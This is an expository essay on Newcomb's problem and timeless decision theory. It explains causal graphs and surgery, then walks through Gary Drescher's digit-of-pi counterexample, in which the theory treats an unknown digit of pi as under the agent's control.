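# Timeless decision theory and the digit-of-pi version of Newcomb's problem

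## Newcomb's problem, transparent boxes and unknown digits of pi

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know how its options will turn out. The usual method is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Philosophers disagree about which probabilities to use. Since 1969, their standard test case has been Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which a very reliable predictor has already acted on a forecast of the agent's choice. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set out timeless decision theory, one attempt to solve this problem, in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). In February of that year, Gary Drescher's *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* described the digit-of-pi problem, a variant in which the theory seems to treat a digit of pi as something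 an agent can choose.

### Two boxes and a predictor

The physicist William Newcomb devised the original problem, and Nozick's *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969) introduced it to philosophers. An agent faces a small transparent box holding $1,000 and a large opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the large box (one-box) or take both (two-box). A predictor with a superb record of forecasting people's choices has already forecast what this agent will do. It put the million in the large box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. Nothing the agent does now can alter the contents. The agent knows all of this.

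| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. An agent who one-boxes then has a 99% chance of finding the million, and an agent who two-boxes has a 1% chance of finding it:

One-box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

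Two-box: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

By the same arithmetic, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, so it only needs to be slightly more accurate than a coin flip.

The case for two-boxing does not depend on the predictor's accuracy. The large box is already full or already empty. If it is full, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and if it is empty, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. Either way the agent is $1,000 better off with both, which philosophers call the dominance argument. Yudkowsky strengthens it by supposing that the large box has no back, so that a friend standing behind it can see what is inside but cannot signal. Whatever the friend sees, she knows that the agent would gain $1,000 by taking the small box as well. A column in Scientific American (1974) had already put a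 similar question to its readers, and many who wrote in objected that dominance reasoning works only when the states of the world are probabilistically independent of the acts. In Newcomb's problem they are not. The two main theories disagree about whether probabilistic independence is the kind that matters.

### The best news and the best effects

Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news, meaning the act that the agent would be gladdest to learn it had performed. In the formula that the philosopher Brad Armendt takes from Richard Jeffrey, the value of an act A is

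V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A & S)

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world S, u(A & S) is the utility of doing A in state S, and P(S | A) is the probability of S given that the agent does A. That conditional probability is P(S & A) divided by P(A). The calculation with the 99% predictor was an evidential one. Learning that one has one-boxed is excellent news about the large box, so evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing.

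Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects. It replaces the conditional probability with the probability of a conditional:

U(A) = Σ P(A > S) × u(A & S)

Here A > S means "if the agent were to do A, S would obtain". Robert Stalnaker proposed this formula in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, as Paul Weirich recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print. Lewis later gave a version without such conditionals. It sorts the possible states of the world by whether and how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its acts, and each state has the same probability whichever act the agent is considering. In Newcomb's problem the two versions agree.

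Let p be the agent's probability that the large box is full. The theory uses the same p for both acts because the choice does not cause the contents. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of p. By this reckoning, an agent who one-boxes would have done better by taking both boxes, even if the predictor is infallible.

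The causal theory has good reasons behind it, even though following it may look like a perverse way to lose a million dollars. Weirich's simplest example is a coin of unknown bias that lands heads. The result is evidence that the next toss will also land heads, but doesn't cause it to. Yudkowsky offers a medical case in which people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who don't, because a gene causes both the abscesses and the habit of chewing. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing lowers the risk of death in both groups, but learning that a friend has taken it up is still a reason to worry, because it suggests that the friend has the gene. Causal decision theory recommends chewing, which is surely right. Evidential decision theory seems to recommend abstaining, because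 abstaining is evidence of not having the gene. Some of its defenders reply that an agent who notices its own craving already has evidence of the gene, so chewing adds none. Proponents of this "tickle defense" generally think, however, that the same reasoning would lead an evidential agent to take both of Newcomb's boxes.

One-boxers ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so rational. Gibbard and Harper answered that a predictor who richly rewards expected irrationality will make irrational people rich, and that this doesn't show which choice is rational. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* quotes a passage by James Joyce in which a character called Rachel takes the extra $1,000 but admits that she wishes she were the type who refuses it. Joyce argues that she envies the options such people get without endorsing their choice. Yudkowsky disagrees. He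 grants that a predictor who paid people for choosing alphabetically would be unfair to everyone else, but argues that Newcomb's predictor pays for an expected decision that anyone can make, however they reach it.

The fact that one-boxers end up richer does not settle the dispute, since gum-chewers also fare worse than abstainers and that is no reason to stop chewing gum. Yudkowsky thinks a better test is what an agent would want to resolve in advance. Before the predictor makes its forecast, even a causal decision theorist would pay to become a committed one-boxer, because the commitment would cause the million to appear. No one has a similar reason to commit to avoiding gum. According to Weirich, causal decision theorists hold that it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box even though one-boxing itself is irrational. Philosophers remain split, with 39.0% choosing both boxes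 and 31.2% choosing one in a 2020 survey cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*.

### Three kinds of dependence

Much of the quarrel comes from running together three ways in which one thing can depend on another.

Causal dependence is the most familiar kind. If Suzy throws a rock at a window and the window shatters, the breakage depends on her throw and not on Billy, who was tying his shoes at the time.

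B depends inferentially on A if learning A would let someone infer something new about B. A forester can learn a tree's age by counting the rings in its stump, although the rings did not cause its age. One can infer causes from effects as easily as effects from causes, and can also infer one effect of a common cause from another, as with the gum and the abscesses.

B depends counterfactually on A if B would have been different had A been different. For example, a dry match lying unstruck in a drawer would have lit if someone had struck it.

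The three usually go together in ordinary life, so distinguishing them takes a special example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) uses a well-known pair of sentences. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody shot Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false, so far as anyone knows, because Oswald acted alone. If we learned that Oswald was innocent, we would conclude that there was another assassin, but not that another assassin had been waiting in case Oswald failed to act.

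Evidential decision theory uses inferential dependence, while causal decision theory uses counterfactual dependence and assumes that what an agent does now makes no difference to what has already happened. Drescher rejects that assumption. In his 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, he asks the audience to imagine a deterministic universe and define a property P. The universe has P at a given moment just in case the laws of physics, applied to its total state at that moment, imply that Drescher's right hand is raised a billion years later. Suppose he would like the universe to have had P a billion years ago. If he raises his hand now, the universe had P then, and if he lowers it, the universe did not. Raising his hand doesn't change the past or cause anything in it, but he argues that he has as much choice about whether the past state had P as he has about his hand. Refusing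 to raise his hand because the past cannot change would be fatalism, and in a deterministic universe the same fatalism would count against every choice.

The example makes one-boxing look much less odd. The predictor examined a state that leads by physical law to one-boxing if and only if the agent one-boxes, and in that case the million is there. A causal decision theorist can answer that "would" in practical reasoning has to hold the past fixed, and that Drescher has only found a complicated way to describe the present position of a hand as a fact about the ancient universe. Drescher concedes that he has no formal theory of the relation he relies on, only cases that such a theory should get right.

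### A million dollars in plain view

Gary Drescher's most demanding case comes from his book *Good and Real* (2006). In it, both boxes are transparent. Before the agent arrives, the predictor simulates the agent looking at a large box with a million dollars in it. The predictor puts a million dollars in the real large box if the simulated agent takes only the large box, and leaves it empty if the simulated agent takes both. The agent then walks in, sees what is in the boxes, and chooses.

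Drescher's predictor forecasts only what the agent would do on seeing the million, and that question has a definite answer for any agent. If the predictor instead had to forecast what the agent will actually do, every forecast would falsify itself for a contrary agent that two-boxes on seeing a full box and one-boxes on seeing an empty one. Under Drescher's rule, this agent finds an empty box because it would take both boxes on seeing the million. It then one-boxes and gets nothing.

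If the agent can see the million in the large box, both standard theories recommend taking both boxes. Causal decision theory does so for the same reason as before. Evidential decision theory now does so too, because the agent already knows what the large box contains and its choice provides no further evidence about it. Given what the agent has seen, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000. (With a perfect simulation, the probability of two-boxing after seeing the million is zero and the conditional probability is undefined, so it is easiest to assume that the predictor very occasionally makes a mistake.) Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* points out that agents who follow either theory end up poor. The simulation shows them taking both boxes, so the predictor leaves the large one empty.

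In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz thinks the standard theories are right to recommend two-boxing, since it guarantees the agent $1,000 more than one-boxing. In the original problem, a one-boxer could at least plead ignorance about what the large box held. When the boxes are transparent, the agent can see that the million is already there and will stay there, so one-boxing means knowingly giving up $1,000. Most people who one-box end up rich, but Schwarz does not think this makes the choice rational.

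Drescher would leave the $1,000 behind. He argues that if he were to take both boxes, the large box would not have contained a million dollars, even though it does and that cannot change. Although this sounds contradictory, it has the same form as any counterfactual about an act that will not happen. Earlier in the talk, he imagines a simulated creature with fruit on one side and a cliff on the other. The creature avoids the cliff because it asks what would happen if it stepped that way, so the question matters even though the program had already determined that the creature would go for the fruit. An agent looking at a full box is in the same position. If the simulation of the agent was accurate, a full box means that the agent will take only that box, and it will do so because it has considered taking both and rejected that option.

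Drescher calls the conclusion shockingly counterintuitive and does not claim to have proved it. But he insists that people who accept it do better than people who reject it, because those who reject it never get to see a million dollars. The two-boxer can accept all of this and still ask why it should matter to someone who is looking at the money now.

### Digits that nobody has looked up

Drescher's later problem adds uncertainty about mathematics to the agent's uncertainty about the contents of a box. Arithmetic alone determines every digit of pi, but a reader who has never looked up the thirty-second digit after the decimal point does not know whether it is zero. Since there are ten possible digits and no evident reason to favor any of them, 0.1 is a sensible probability, and $10 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the digit is zero. Anyone who checks will become nearly certain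 that the digit is zero, which it is, and the only relevant fact they learn about the physical world is what a book or a computer displays. For a digit so far out that the agent cannot hope to compute it, the probability stays at 0.1, which is the figure Drescher uses.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a fact that mathematics or logic alone settles but that one has not computed or proved. It fits badly with textbook probability, whose axioms give probability 1 to every logical truth and 0 to every logical falsehood. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would therefore never assign 0.1 to a statement about a digit of pi, but real agents have limited time and must bet on such statements before they can settle them.

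They also have to reason from mathematical claims that they can neither prove nor refute, and no one has a fully satisfactory account of how they should. Drescher's post gives an example from number theory. Mathematicians knew that the Taniyama conjecture, a claim about elliptic curves, implied Fermat's Last Theorem before they knew whether the conjecture was true, and they were right to take the implication seriously. But in elementary logic "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, so "if 2 = 1, then Fermat's Last Theorem holds" is also valid, and nobody thought it worth pursuing. Mathematicians evidently distinguish between the two implications in a way that the elementary rule for "if" does not capture.

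An agent can also be logically uncertain about itself. Drescher treats choosing as a computation in which the agent works out what would be true if it took each option, then selects one. If the agent is a deterministic program, its output on a given input is a logical fact, like a digit of pi, and the agent does not know it until it finishes deliberating. Timeless decision theory starts from this observation. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* summarizes the theory in one sentence, saying that an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of an abstract computation.

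Inferential dependence applies easily to mathematical facts, since proving the Taniyama conjecture would tell a mathematician something about Fermat's Last Theorem. Counterfactual dependence is much harder to make sense of. There is no possible situation in which the thirty-second digit of pi is seven, and on Stalnaker's account a counterfactual with an impossible "if" clause is true whatever follows the "then". An agent that asks what would happen if its own program returned a different answer may also be asking about an impossible situation.

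## How timeless decision theory links a choice to other computations

Timeless decision theory keeps most of the procedure of causal decision theory. An agent still imagines each option, works out what would follow, and takes the option with the best expected outcome. But the agent imagines varying the output of its own decision program, along with everything that depends on that output, whereas a causal decision theorist imagines varying a physical act, such as reaching for one box or two. The method comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who used diagrams of causes and effects to work out counterfactuals.

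### Causal graphs and surgery

In a causal graph, each node is a variable, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly influences the second. In Yudkowsky's example, the season influences whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler both influence how wet the sidewalk is, and wetness influences how slippery it is. Each node's probabilities depend only on its parents, the nodes with arrows pointing into it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a complete scenario. Suppose there is a 25% chance that it is summer, an 80% chance of no rain in summer, a 30% chance that the sprinkler is on in summer, a 99% chance that the sidewalk is then damp, and an 80% chance that a damp sidewalk is treacherous. The probability of all five together is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.99 × 0.8, or about 4.8%.

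The graph also predicts what would happen if someone interfered. Seeing a wet sidewalk is evidence of rain, but pouring water on the sidewalk doesn't make rain more likely. Pearl represents the pouring by surgery, which deletes the arrows into the wetness node, sets the node to "wet", and recomputes only what lies downstream. The sidewalk becomes more slippery, while the season, the rain and the sprinkler keep their old probabilities.

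Surgery also gives a definite meaning to many counterfactuals. The 2009 blog post *Decision theory* uses the example "If last Wednesday had been sunny, there would have been more beach-goers". To evaluate this sentence, one keeps the day as Wednesday, sets the weather to sunny, ignores the season that would normally influence the weather, and recalculates the number of people on the beach.

Evidential decision theory treats an act as something the agent observes, while causal decision theory treats it as something the agent sets by surgery. If Newcomb's predictor examines the agent at 7 a.m. and the agent chooses at 8 a.m., the agent's state of mind at 7 influences both the prediction and the choice. Surgery on the choice cuts its link to that state of mind. Causal decision theory therefore assigns the same probability to the box being full whichever act the agent chooses, and recommends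 taking both boxes.

Yudkowsky thinks this calculation gives a bad forecast as well as a bad choice. Suppose the predictor has filled the large box in 63 of the last 100 games. A causal agent that doesn't yet know its own decision might assign a 63% chance to finding the million after taking both boxes. If a third button took both boxes and staked $100 on a bet paying $500 if the large box is full, the agent would press it. It would then find the large box empty and leave with $900. A causal agent that foresaw its own decision would refuse the bet but still take both boxes.

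### Two calculators and one unknown answer

In a causal graph, if two events are correlated and neither influences the other, they should have a common cause, and someone who knows all their common causes should learn nothing more about one event from the other. For example, suppose someone seals copies of a letter in two envelopes and sends one to Mars and the other to Venus. Anyone who opens the Mars envelope learns what is in the Venus envelope, unless they read the letter before it was sealed and so already knew.

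*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* replaces the envelopes with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both about to compute 123 × 456. Suppose you know the exact physical state of both machines but have not done the multiplication. You then know all the physical common causes, so under the rule your remaining uncertainty about the two displays should be independent. Yet when you see 56,088 on the Mars calculator, you can conclude that the Venus calculator shows the same number before any signal could have traveled between them.

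Yudkowsky shows why this matters with bets on calculators that each compute 678 × 987. A reliable source says that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you assign each a probability of 50%. If the displays were independent, there would be a 25% chance that the first showed 669,186 and the second showed 669,168, and you should pay 10 cents for a ticket that pays $100 if this happens. But the calculators compute the same product, so the ticket is worthless unless one of them malfunctions.

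Only the unknown product is left to explain the correlation, so Yudkowsky gives that product its own node, with an arrow to each display. The graph now assigns 50% probability to both displays showing 669,186, 50% to both showing 669,168, and zero to a disagreement. It can also represent unreliable machines. If two of three calculators show 56,088 and the third shows 56,086, each display is evidence about the answer, and the third machine has probably made a mistake.

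Yudkowsky calls the new node the "Platonic output" of the computation, but says that it only represents uncertainty, and that uncertainty about mathematics happens to follow the same rules of correlation as uncertainty about causes. He denies that the arrow from a product to a calculator display means that arithmetic physically acts on the screen. A commenter on *Decision theory* objected that we compare two similar plants directly, without calling them instances of a Platonic plant, and that we should treat two calculating processes the same way. The commenter also warned that talk of a shared abstract computation can obscure the need to show that two processes really compute the same thing, which is sometimes impossible. The first objection does not refute the betting argument, since the graph needs something to represent the correlation, whatever we call it. The warning is more serious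 for a decision theory that has to specify which processes share an agent's computation.

### Choosing the output of a computation

A deterministic agent's decision is also the answer to a computation. Yudkowsky distinguishes an algorithm, whose output varies with its input, from a computation, whose inputs are fixed and which therefore has only one possible output. "Multiply by X" is an algorithm, and 678 × 987 is a computation. Let C be the agent's decision computation, with all the agent's beliefs, desires and observations filled in. Timeless decision theory gives the output of C its own node in the causal graph and performs surgery on that node.

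In the notation used earlier for causal decision theory, the formula from *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* becomes

T(A) = Σ P(C yields A > O | K) × u(O)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes O, u(O) is the utility of an outcome, and K stands for the rest of the universe as the agent understands it. "C yields A > O" means "if C were to return A, O would obtain". An agent applies the formula as follows:

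1. It draws a causal graph of its situation, with a node for the output of C and for any other unknown mathematical answer that matters.
2. It fills in the starting state of C, including its own desires and beliefs.
3. It picks a possible output, cuts the arrows that point into the output node, and sets the node to that output.
4. It recomputes everything downstream, including its own physical act, the acts of any copies of itself, and the effects of those acts. It leaves the other nodes alone.
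5. It calculates the expected utility of the result.
6. It repeats the last three steps for every other output, then returns the output with the highest expected utility.

Yudkowsky's follow-up post, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), explains why the procedure needs surgery rather than ordinary inference. Suppose action 6 is worth $6 and action 7 is worth $7, and an agent knows that it always picks the most valuable action. It might reason that if it chose action 6, action 6 would have to be worth at least $7. This follows from what the agent knows about itself, but it gives the wrong value for action 6. Surgery prevents the mistake by cutting the link between the output and the reasons that produced it, so the agent can imagine a different output without revising its beliefs about how good the options are.

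### Newcomb's problem without backward causation

Yudkowsky makes Newcomb's problem less mysterious by describing how the predictor works. The subject of the experiment is Andy, an uploaded human whose mind runs as a deterministic program on a computer. At 7 a.m. the predictor copies Andy and his surroundings. It runs the copy through the whole experiment, fills or empties the large box according to the copy's choice, and lets the original Andy choose at 8 a.m. The copy and the original run the same program on the same inputs, like the calculators on Mars and Venus. The output of C has one arrow to the copy's choice, which determines what is in the box, and another to Andy's choice at 8 a.m.

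| Output of C | The copy's choice | Large box | Andy receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box | Two-box | Empty | $1,000 |

C therefore returns "one-box". If the predictor is right only 99% of the time, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from C to the forecast and gives it a 1% chance of error. The expected payoffs are then the same as in the evidential calculation, and one-boxing is still better. He points the arrow in this direction because changing Andy's program would change the forecast, but not vice versa. He admits that this treatment of imperfect predictors is somewhat ad hoc.

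Unlike a simple evidential theory, timeless decision theory recommends chewing gum. The gene that causes throat abscesses is not downstream of C, so surgery on C does not change the probability that the agent has the gene. Like the tickle defense, this argument assumes that agents can observe their own desires, so that a craving for gum is already part of C's starting state. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* acknowledges that the theory as formulated does not cover an agent that cannot observe its own desires.

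Andy's act at eight matches the copy's act at seven because both depend on the output of C, a mathematical fact with no date. Nothing in the Newcomb graph runs backward in time, and Andy's act has no influence on the copy's. Yudkowsky says the choice determines the contents of the box without changing them. An egg changes if it is whole at seven and broken at eight, but the contents of the large box stay the same throughout the game.

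Yudkowsky tests this distinction on a variant that Martin Gardner published in 1974. The large box is transparent and contains a large number written on paper. The agent wins a million dollars if the number is prime, but cannot check whether it is. The predictor wrote down a prime only if it expected the agent to one-box. Gardner remarked that nobody can make a composite number prime by an act of will. Yudkowsky agrees, but replies that nobody can change their own decision either, since a deterministic program has only one output.

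This reply makes one-boxing sound stranger than it needs to be. If C had returned "two-box", the predictor would have written down a different number, but this doesn't require that whether any particular number is prime depends on C.

### Why the theory sets an output

An agent could one-box without using a node for a mathematical answer. *Decision theory* compares three places to perform surgery. An agent that sets its own action two-boxes, because the action does not affect the predictor's forecast. An agent that sets its "innards", the physical circuitry that turns its observations into actions, one-boxes because the predictor scanned that circuitry. An agent that sets the output of its algorithm also one-boxes.

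Surgery on an agent's circuitry and surgery on its algorithm's output lead to different choices in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose two agents run the same algorithm far apart and neither has ever examined the other. One agent's circuitry has no physical effect on the other agent, so surgery on the circuitry favors defection. Surgery on the shared output changes both choices, so an agent that reasons this way will cooperate if it thinks its opponent is likely enough to run the same algorithm.

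A timeless agent can also recompute facts it has already observed. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver who is good at predicting people finds an agent dying of thirst in the desert, and will take it to the city only if it will pay $100 on arrival. Once they reach the city, both standard theories recommend keeping the money, since the rescue has already happened. According to *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, a timeless agent reasons that if it had decided not to pay, the driver would have left it in the desert. The rescue is downstream of C, so the agent recomputes it even though it is already in the city. It therefore pays, and the driver, foreseeing this, picks it up. The same reasoning favors leaving the $1,000 behind in Drescher's transparent boxes.

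This requires an agent to imagine outputs that C cannot return. Yudkowsky thinks every deterministic agent has to do this, not just those that follow his theory. He argues that the causal theorist's imagined worlds are worse, since they contain a contradiction the agent can already see. In them, Andy takes one box while a perfect copy of him takes both, which is like imagining that 678 × 987 has one value on Mars and another on Venus. A timeless agent also imagines impossible worlds, but it doesn't yet know which of the worlds it imagines are impossible.

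A causal theorist can answer that the right way to imagine one-boxing is to suppose that some outside force, unknown to the predictor, presses the button. Andy's button press can then differ from his copy's without any contradiction in arithmetic. Yudkowsky acknowledges this reply and grants that no experiment can settle the dispute, because the two sides agree about what follows from the choice an agent actually makes and disagree only about the choices it doesn't make. He prefers the timeless counterfactuals partly because an agent that uses them can try another choice and get the result it expected, and partly because it ends up with the million dollars.

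In a reply to *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Drescher was at first impressed, calling the theory "more promising than any other decision theory I'm aware of", including his own efforts. He also suggested restating it by starting with a particular person's physical act and asking what would be true "if-timelessly" that act occurred. The answer includes whatever follows from the output of the person's decision computation, wherever a physical system carries out that computation. This restatement made the theory easier to compare with its rivals, since each could be seen as a different view about what to hold fixed when imagining an act.

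### Which other computations depend on C?

The procedure requires recomputing everything downstream of C but gives no method for finding out what is downstream. Physical causes can be tested, for example by pouring water on a sidewalk to see whether it starts to rain. But no one can set 123 × 456 to a different value and see what else in mathematics changes, so the arrows between mathematical nodes have to be determined another way.

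If every predictor ran an exact copy of the agent, this would hardly matter, because the agent and the copy would share a single node. But predictors may take shortcuts. Yudkowsky recalls the story of the young Gauss, whose teacher told him to add the numbers from 1 to 100. Gauss found the answer, 5,050, without adding them one by one. A predictor could find the output of C without carrying out all its steps. If the predictor can prove that its shortcut always gives the same answer as C, Yudkowsky accepts using a single node for both computations.

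The link is harder to model when the match is only probable. Suppose Andy makes his choice in a room with green walls, and the predictor simulates him a million times in rooms of other colors. In 999 out of every 1,000 simulations, he takes one box. The predictor can be confident that the real Andy will do the same, but strictly speaking it has run different computations, because the inputs were different. Yudkowsky suspects that Bayesian networks, which include Pearl's causal graphs, are poorly suited to uncertainty about related mathematical claims, and he leaves a better method to future work. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* also lists dependence between computations among the unfinished parts of the theory, but it still requires agents to treat their choice as determining all "computations dependent on that logical computation".

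The theory therefore needed a definition of "dependent". Drescher asked for one, and *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* begins with Yudkowsky's answer. Another computation D, such as the predictor's simulation, depends on C if supposing that C has a particular output lets us infer new logical facts about D.

The definition works well when D is an exact copy of C, because whatever we suppose C returns, we can infer that D returns the same. It also works for a shortcut that provably gives the same answer as C, and for a program that always returns the opposite. And it excludes most irrelevant computations. We can infer nothing about 123 × 456 from supposing that C returns "one-box", so the product stays the same when the agent imagines a different choice.

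But this is inferential dependence, the relation that lets a forester learn a tree's age from its rings. Surgery is supposed to limit such inferences. Once the graph is complete, surgery stops the agent from reasoning from a wet sidewalk back to rain, or from choosing action 6 to the conclusion that action 6 is worth $7. The definition applies earlier, when the agent is deciding which arrows to draw, and it counts any inference from C to D as a reason for putting D downstream of C.

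Inference also works in both directions. If supposing an output of C makes some output of D more likely, then learning that D has that output makes the corresponding output of C more likely. But an arrow in a causal graph points only one way, and the definition gives no reason to draw it from C to D rather than from D to C. The direction doesn't matter for an exact copy, because C and D are then the same computation and can share a node.

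The definition also does not limit which other facts an agent may use in making the inference. With an exact copy, the agent relies on the fact that the same program with the same input always gives the same output, which would be true whatever it chose. But an agent might also learn of a connection between its own output and some unrelated mathematical fact, as it does in Drescher's problem by looking into a box.

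## The digit-of-pi problem step by step

In the transparent-box problem from *Good and Real*, a full box means that the predictor expects the agent to one-box. In Drescher's later problem, the contents of the box also depend on a digit of pi, so a full box no longer guarantees that the predictor expects this.

### The rule for filling the box

The predictor has an infallible simulator, D, which returns true if the agent would one-box on seeing a million dollars in the large box. It also has a module, E, which returns true if the ith digit of pi is zero, where i is an enormous number that the predictor picks at random. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if exactly one of D and E returns true, and otherwise leaves it empty. The small box holds $1,000 as usual.

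| D: would the agent one-box on seeing $1M? | E: is the digit zero? | D xor E | Large box |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | False | Empty |
| True | False | True | $1,000,000 |
| False | True | True | $1,000,000 |
| False | False | False | Empty |

The agent knows this rule, and the predictor tells it the value of i. The agent gives the digit a 0.1 probability of being zero, then looks at the large box and sees the million.

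Only two rows of the table fit what the agent sees. Either it will one-box and the digit is not zero, or it will two-box and the digit is zero. It won't know which until it has decided.

The predictor announces i, so the agent knows which digit of pi the predictor picked but not its value. Because i is enormous, the agent can't calculate the digit. An agent that knew the digit and saw that the box was full could deduce its own choice before making it.

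The random selection of i also matters. A commenter on *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* suggested that C's output might lead the predictor to pick a suitable i. The agent would then control which digit the predictor looks at, which is much less strange than controlling the digit's value. Another commenter replied that any large enough i is suitable, whatever C returns. The first commenter later concluded that this idea probably doesn't save the theory.

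### Is the set-up coherent?

Some readers thought the problem contradicted itself, partly because Drescher's post at first left out the condition that D forecasts what the agent does if it sees the million. He added the condition after they objected.

One objector, JGWeissman, thought the problem might not describe a possible situation. The objection concerned the contrary agent, which two-boxes only when it sees a full box. Suppose the predictor had to forecast what this agent will actually do. If the digit is not zero, the predictor fills the box by the same rule as in the earlier problem, so any forecast would again lead the agent to do the opposite. The predictor could obey its rule if the digit were zero, but nothing guarantees that it is.

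Drescher answers that D simulates only the case of a full box, so D is false for this agent. If the digit is not zero, the agent finds an empty box and one-boxes. This doesn't contradict D, because D doesn't predict what the agent would do on seeing an empty box. If the digit is zero, the agent finds the million and takes both boxes, as the simulator predicted. Whatever the agent's policy, D and E both have definite values before the agent arrives, and the table gives the box's contents for every pair of values. JGWeissman accepted that this dealt with the basic transparent-box problem but said he would have to think again about the version with pi.

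The same answer explains why D doesn't run forever. A commenter objected that D has to run a copy of the agent, that the agent's choice depends on what it sees in the box, and that what it sees depends on D's output, which would create an infinite loop. There is no loop, because D always shows the simulated agent a full box, whatever the real one will contain, and so doesn't need its own result first. In a comment about the earlier transparent-box problem, collected in *All of Gary_Drescher's Comments + Replies*, Drescher describes the predictor's task as finding what the agent's source code returns when given the million as input. That output is defined even if the real agent never sees a million dollars.

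Another commenter objected that an agent who sees the million and still two-boxes has proved the predictor wrong. This would be true in the version from *Good and Real*, where the predictor fills the box only if it expects one-boxing. In the digit-of-pi problem, the predictor may have correctly expected two-boxing and filled the box because the digit is zero. The commenter then argued that in this case the million was there because the digit was already zero, so the two-boxing didn't make it zero. Drescher agreed and said this was consistent with everything in his post. His complaint was that timeless decision theory, as Yudkowsky had defined it, implied otherwise.

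Adding the digit also lets Drescher make the simulator infallible. A perfect simulation caused a difficulty in the earlier problem, but it does not here, because both choices are now compatible with everything the agent knows.

### How the theory puts the digit under the agent's control

The inputs to C, the agent's decision computation, now include the sight of the million. D simulates the agent making that very observation, so D's answer always matches C's output. The faulty recommendation follows in seven steps:

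1. The large box is full, so exactly one of D and E is true.
2. D is true if C returns "one-box" and false if C returns "two-box".
3. Suppose C returns "one-box". Then D is true, so E is false and the digit is not zero.
4. Suppose instead that C returns "two-box". Then D is false, so E is true and the digit is zero.
5. Supposing an output of C therefore lets the agent infer something new about E. By Yudkowsky's definition, E depends on C.
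6. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* requires the agent to treat its choice as determining every computation that depends on C. When the agent performs surgery on C, it must therefore recompute E as well.
7. The agent now imagines a nonzero digit if it one-boxes and a zero if it two-boxes. If it wants the digit to be zero badly enough, the theory recommends two-boxing in order to make it zero.

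Suppose the agent holds a ticket that pays $10 million if the digit is zero. Following the theory, it would take both boxes, believing that this choice secures the $10 million, even though the digit was settled before the agent, the predictor or the ticket existed.

The first four steps are sound. If an agent takes both boxes while looking at the million and later looks up the digit, it will find that the digit is zero. It would be right to bet heavily on this as soon as it knew it was going to two-box. The argument first goes wrong at step 5, which uses the definition to turn a correct inference into a claim about what the agent controls.

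The dependence appears only when the agent looks into the box. Before that, if the agent supposes that C returns "one-box", it can infer that D is true, but the probability of a zero stays at 0.1. The probability is also 0.1 if it supposes that C returns "two-box". Once the agent has seen the million, the probability is 0 if it supposes "one-box" and 1 if it supposes "two-box". Yudkowsky defined dependence relative to the agent's current knowledge of logical facts, and seeing the million adds "exactly one of D and E is true" to that knowledge.

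A stricter version of the definition would not help. Yudkowsky described a "nice form" of dependence, in which every possible output of C lets the agent infer the exact output of the other computation. He expected looser connections to be harder to handle and thought they might require probabilities. C and E meet the condition for the nice form, since each choice implies a definite answer about the digit, so an agent that ignored every looser connection would still count E as dependent on C.

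### The extra $1,000 is enough

Drescher gives his agent a strong preference about the digit. The same reasoning leads to two-boxing without one, as a further calculation shows, though it is not part of Drescher's own argument. Let V be the value in dollars that the agent places on the digit being zero, and suppose that it values money in proportion to the amount. When it performs surgery on C and recomputes D, E and the contents of the box, it gets:

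One-box: D is true and E is false, so the box is full. Value: $1,000,000

Two-box: D is false and E is true, so the box is full. Value: $1,001,000 + V

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 + V more than one-boxing. If the agent doesn't care about pi, V is zero and the advantage is just the $1,000 in the small box. The theory would recommend one-boxing only if the agent preferred a nonzero digit and valued it at more than $1,000.

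The agent imagines the million in the box whether it one-boxes or two-boxes, because D and E change together. When it imagines switching from one-boxing to two-boxing, D goes from true to false and E goes from false to true. Exactly one of them is still true, so the agent has no reason to leave the $1,000 behind. If it kept E false while changing D, neither would be true, and it would imagine an empty box. The theory handles the transparent boxes in *Good and Real* this second way, so imagining two-boxing means imagining that the million was never there.

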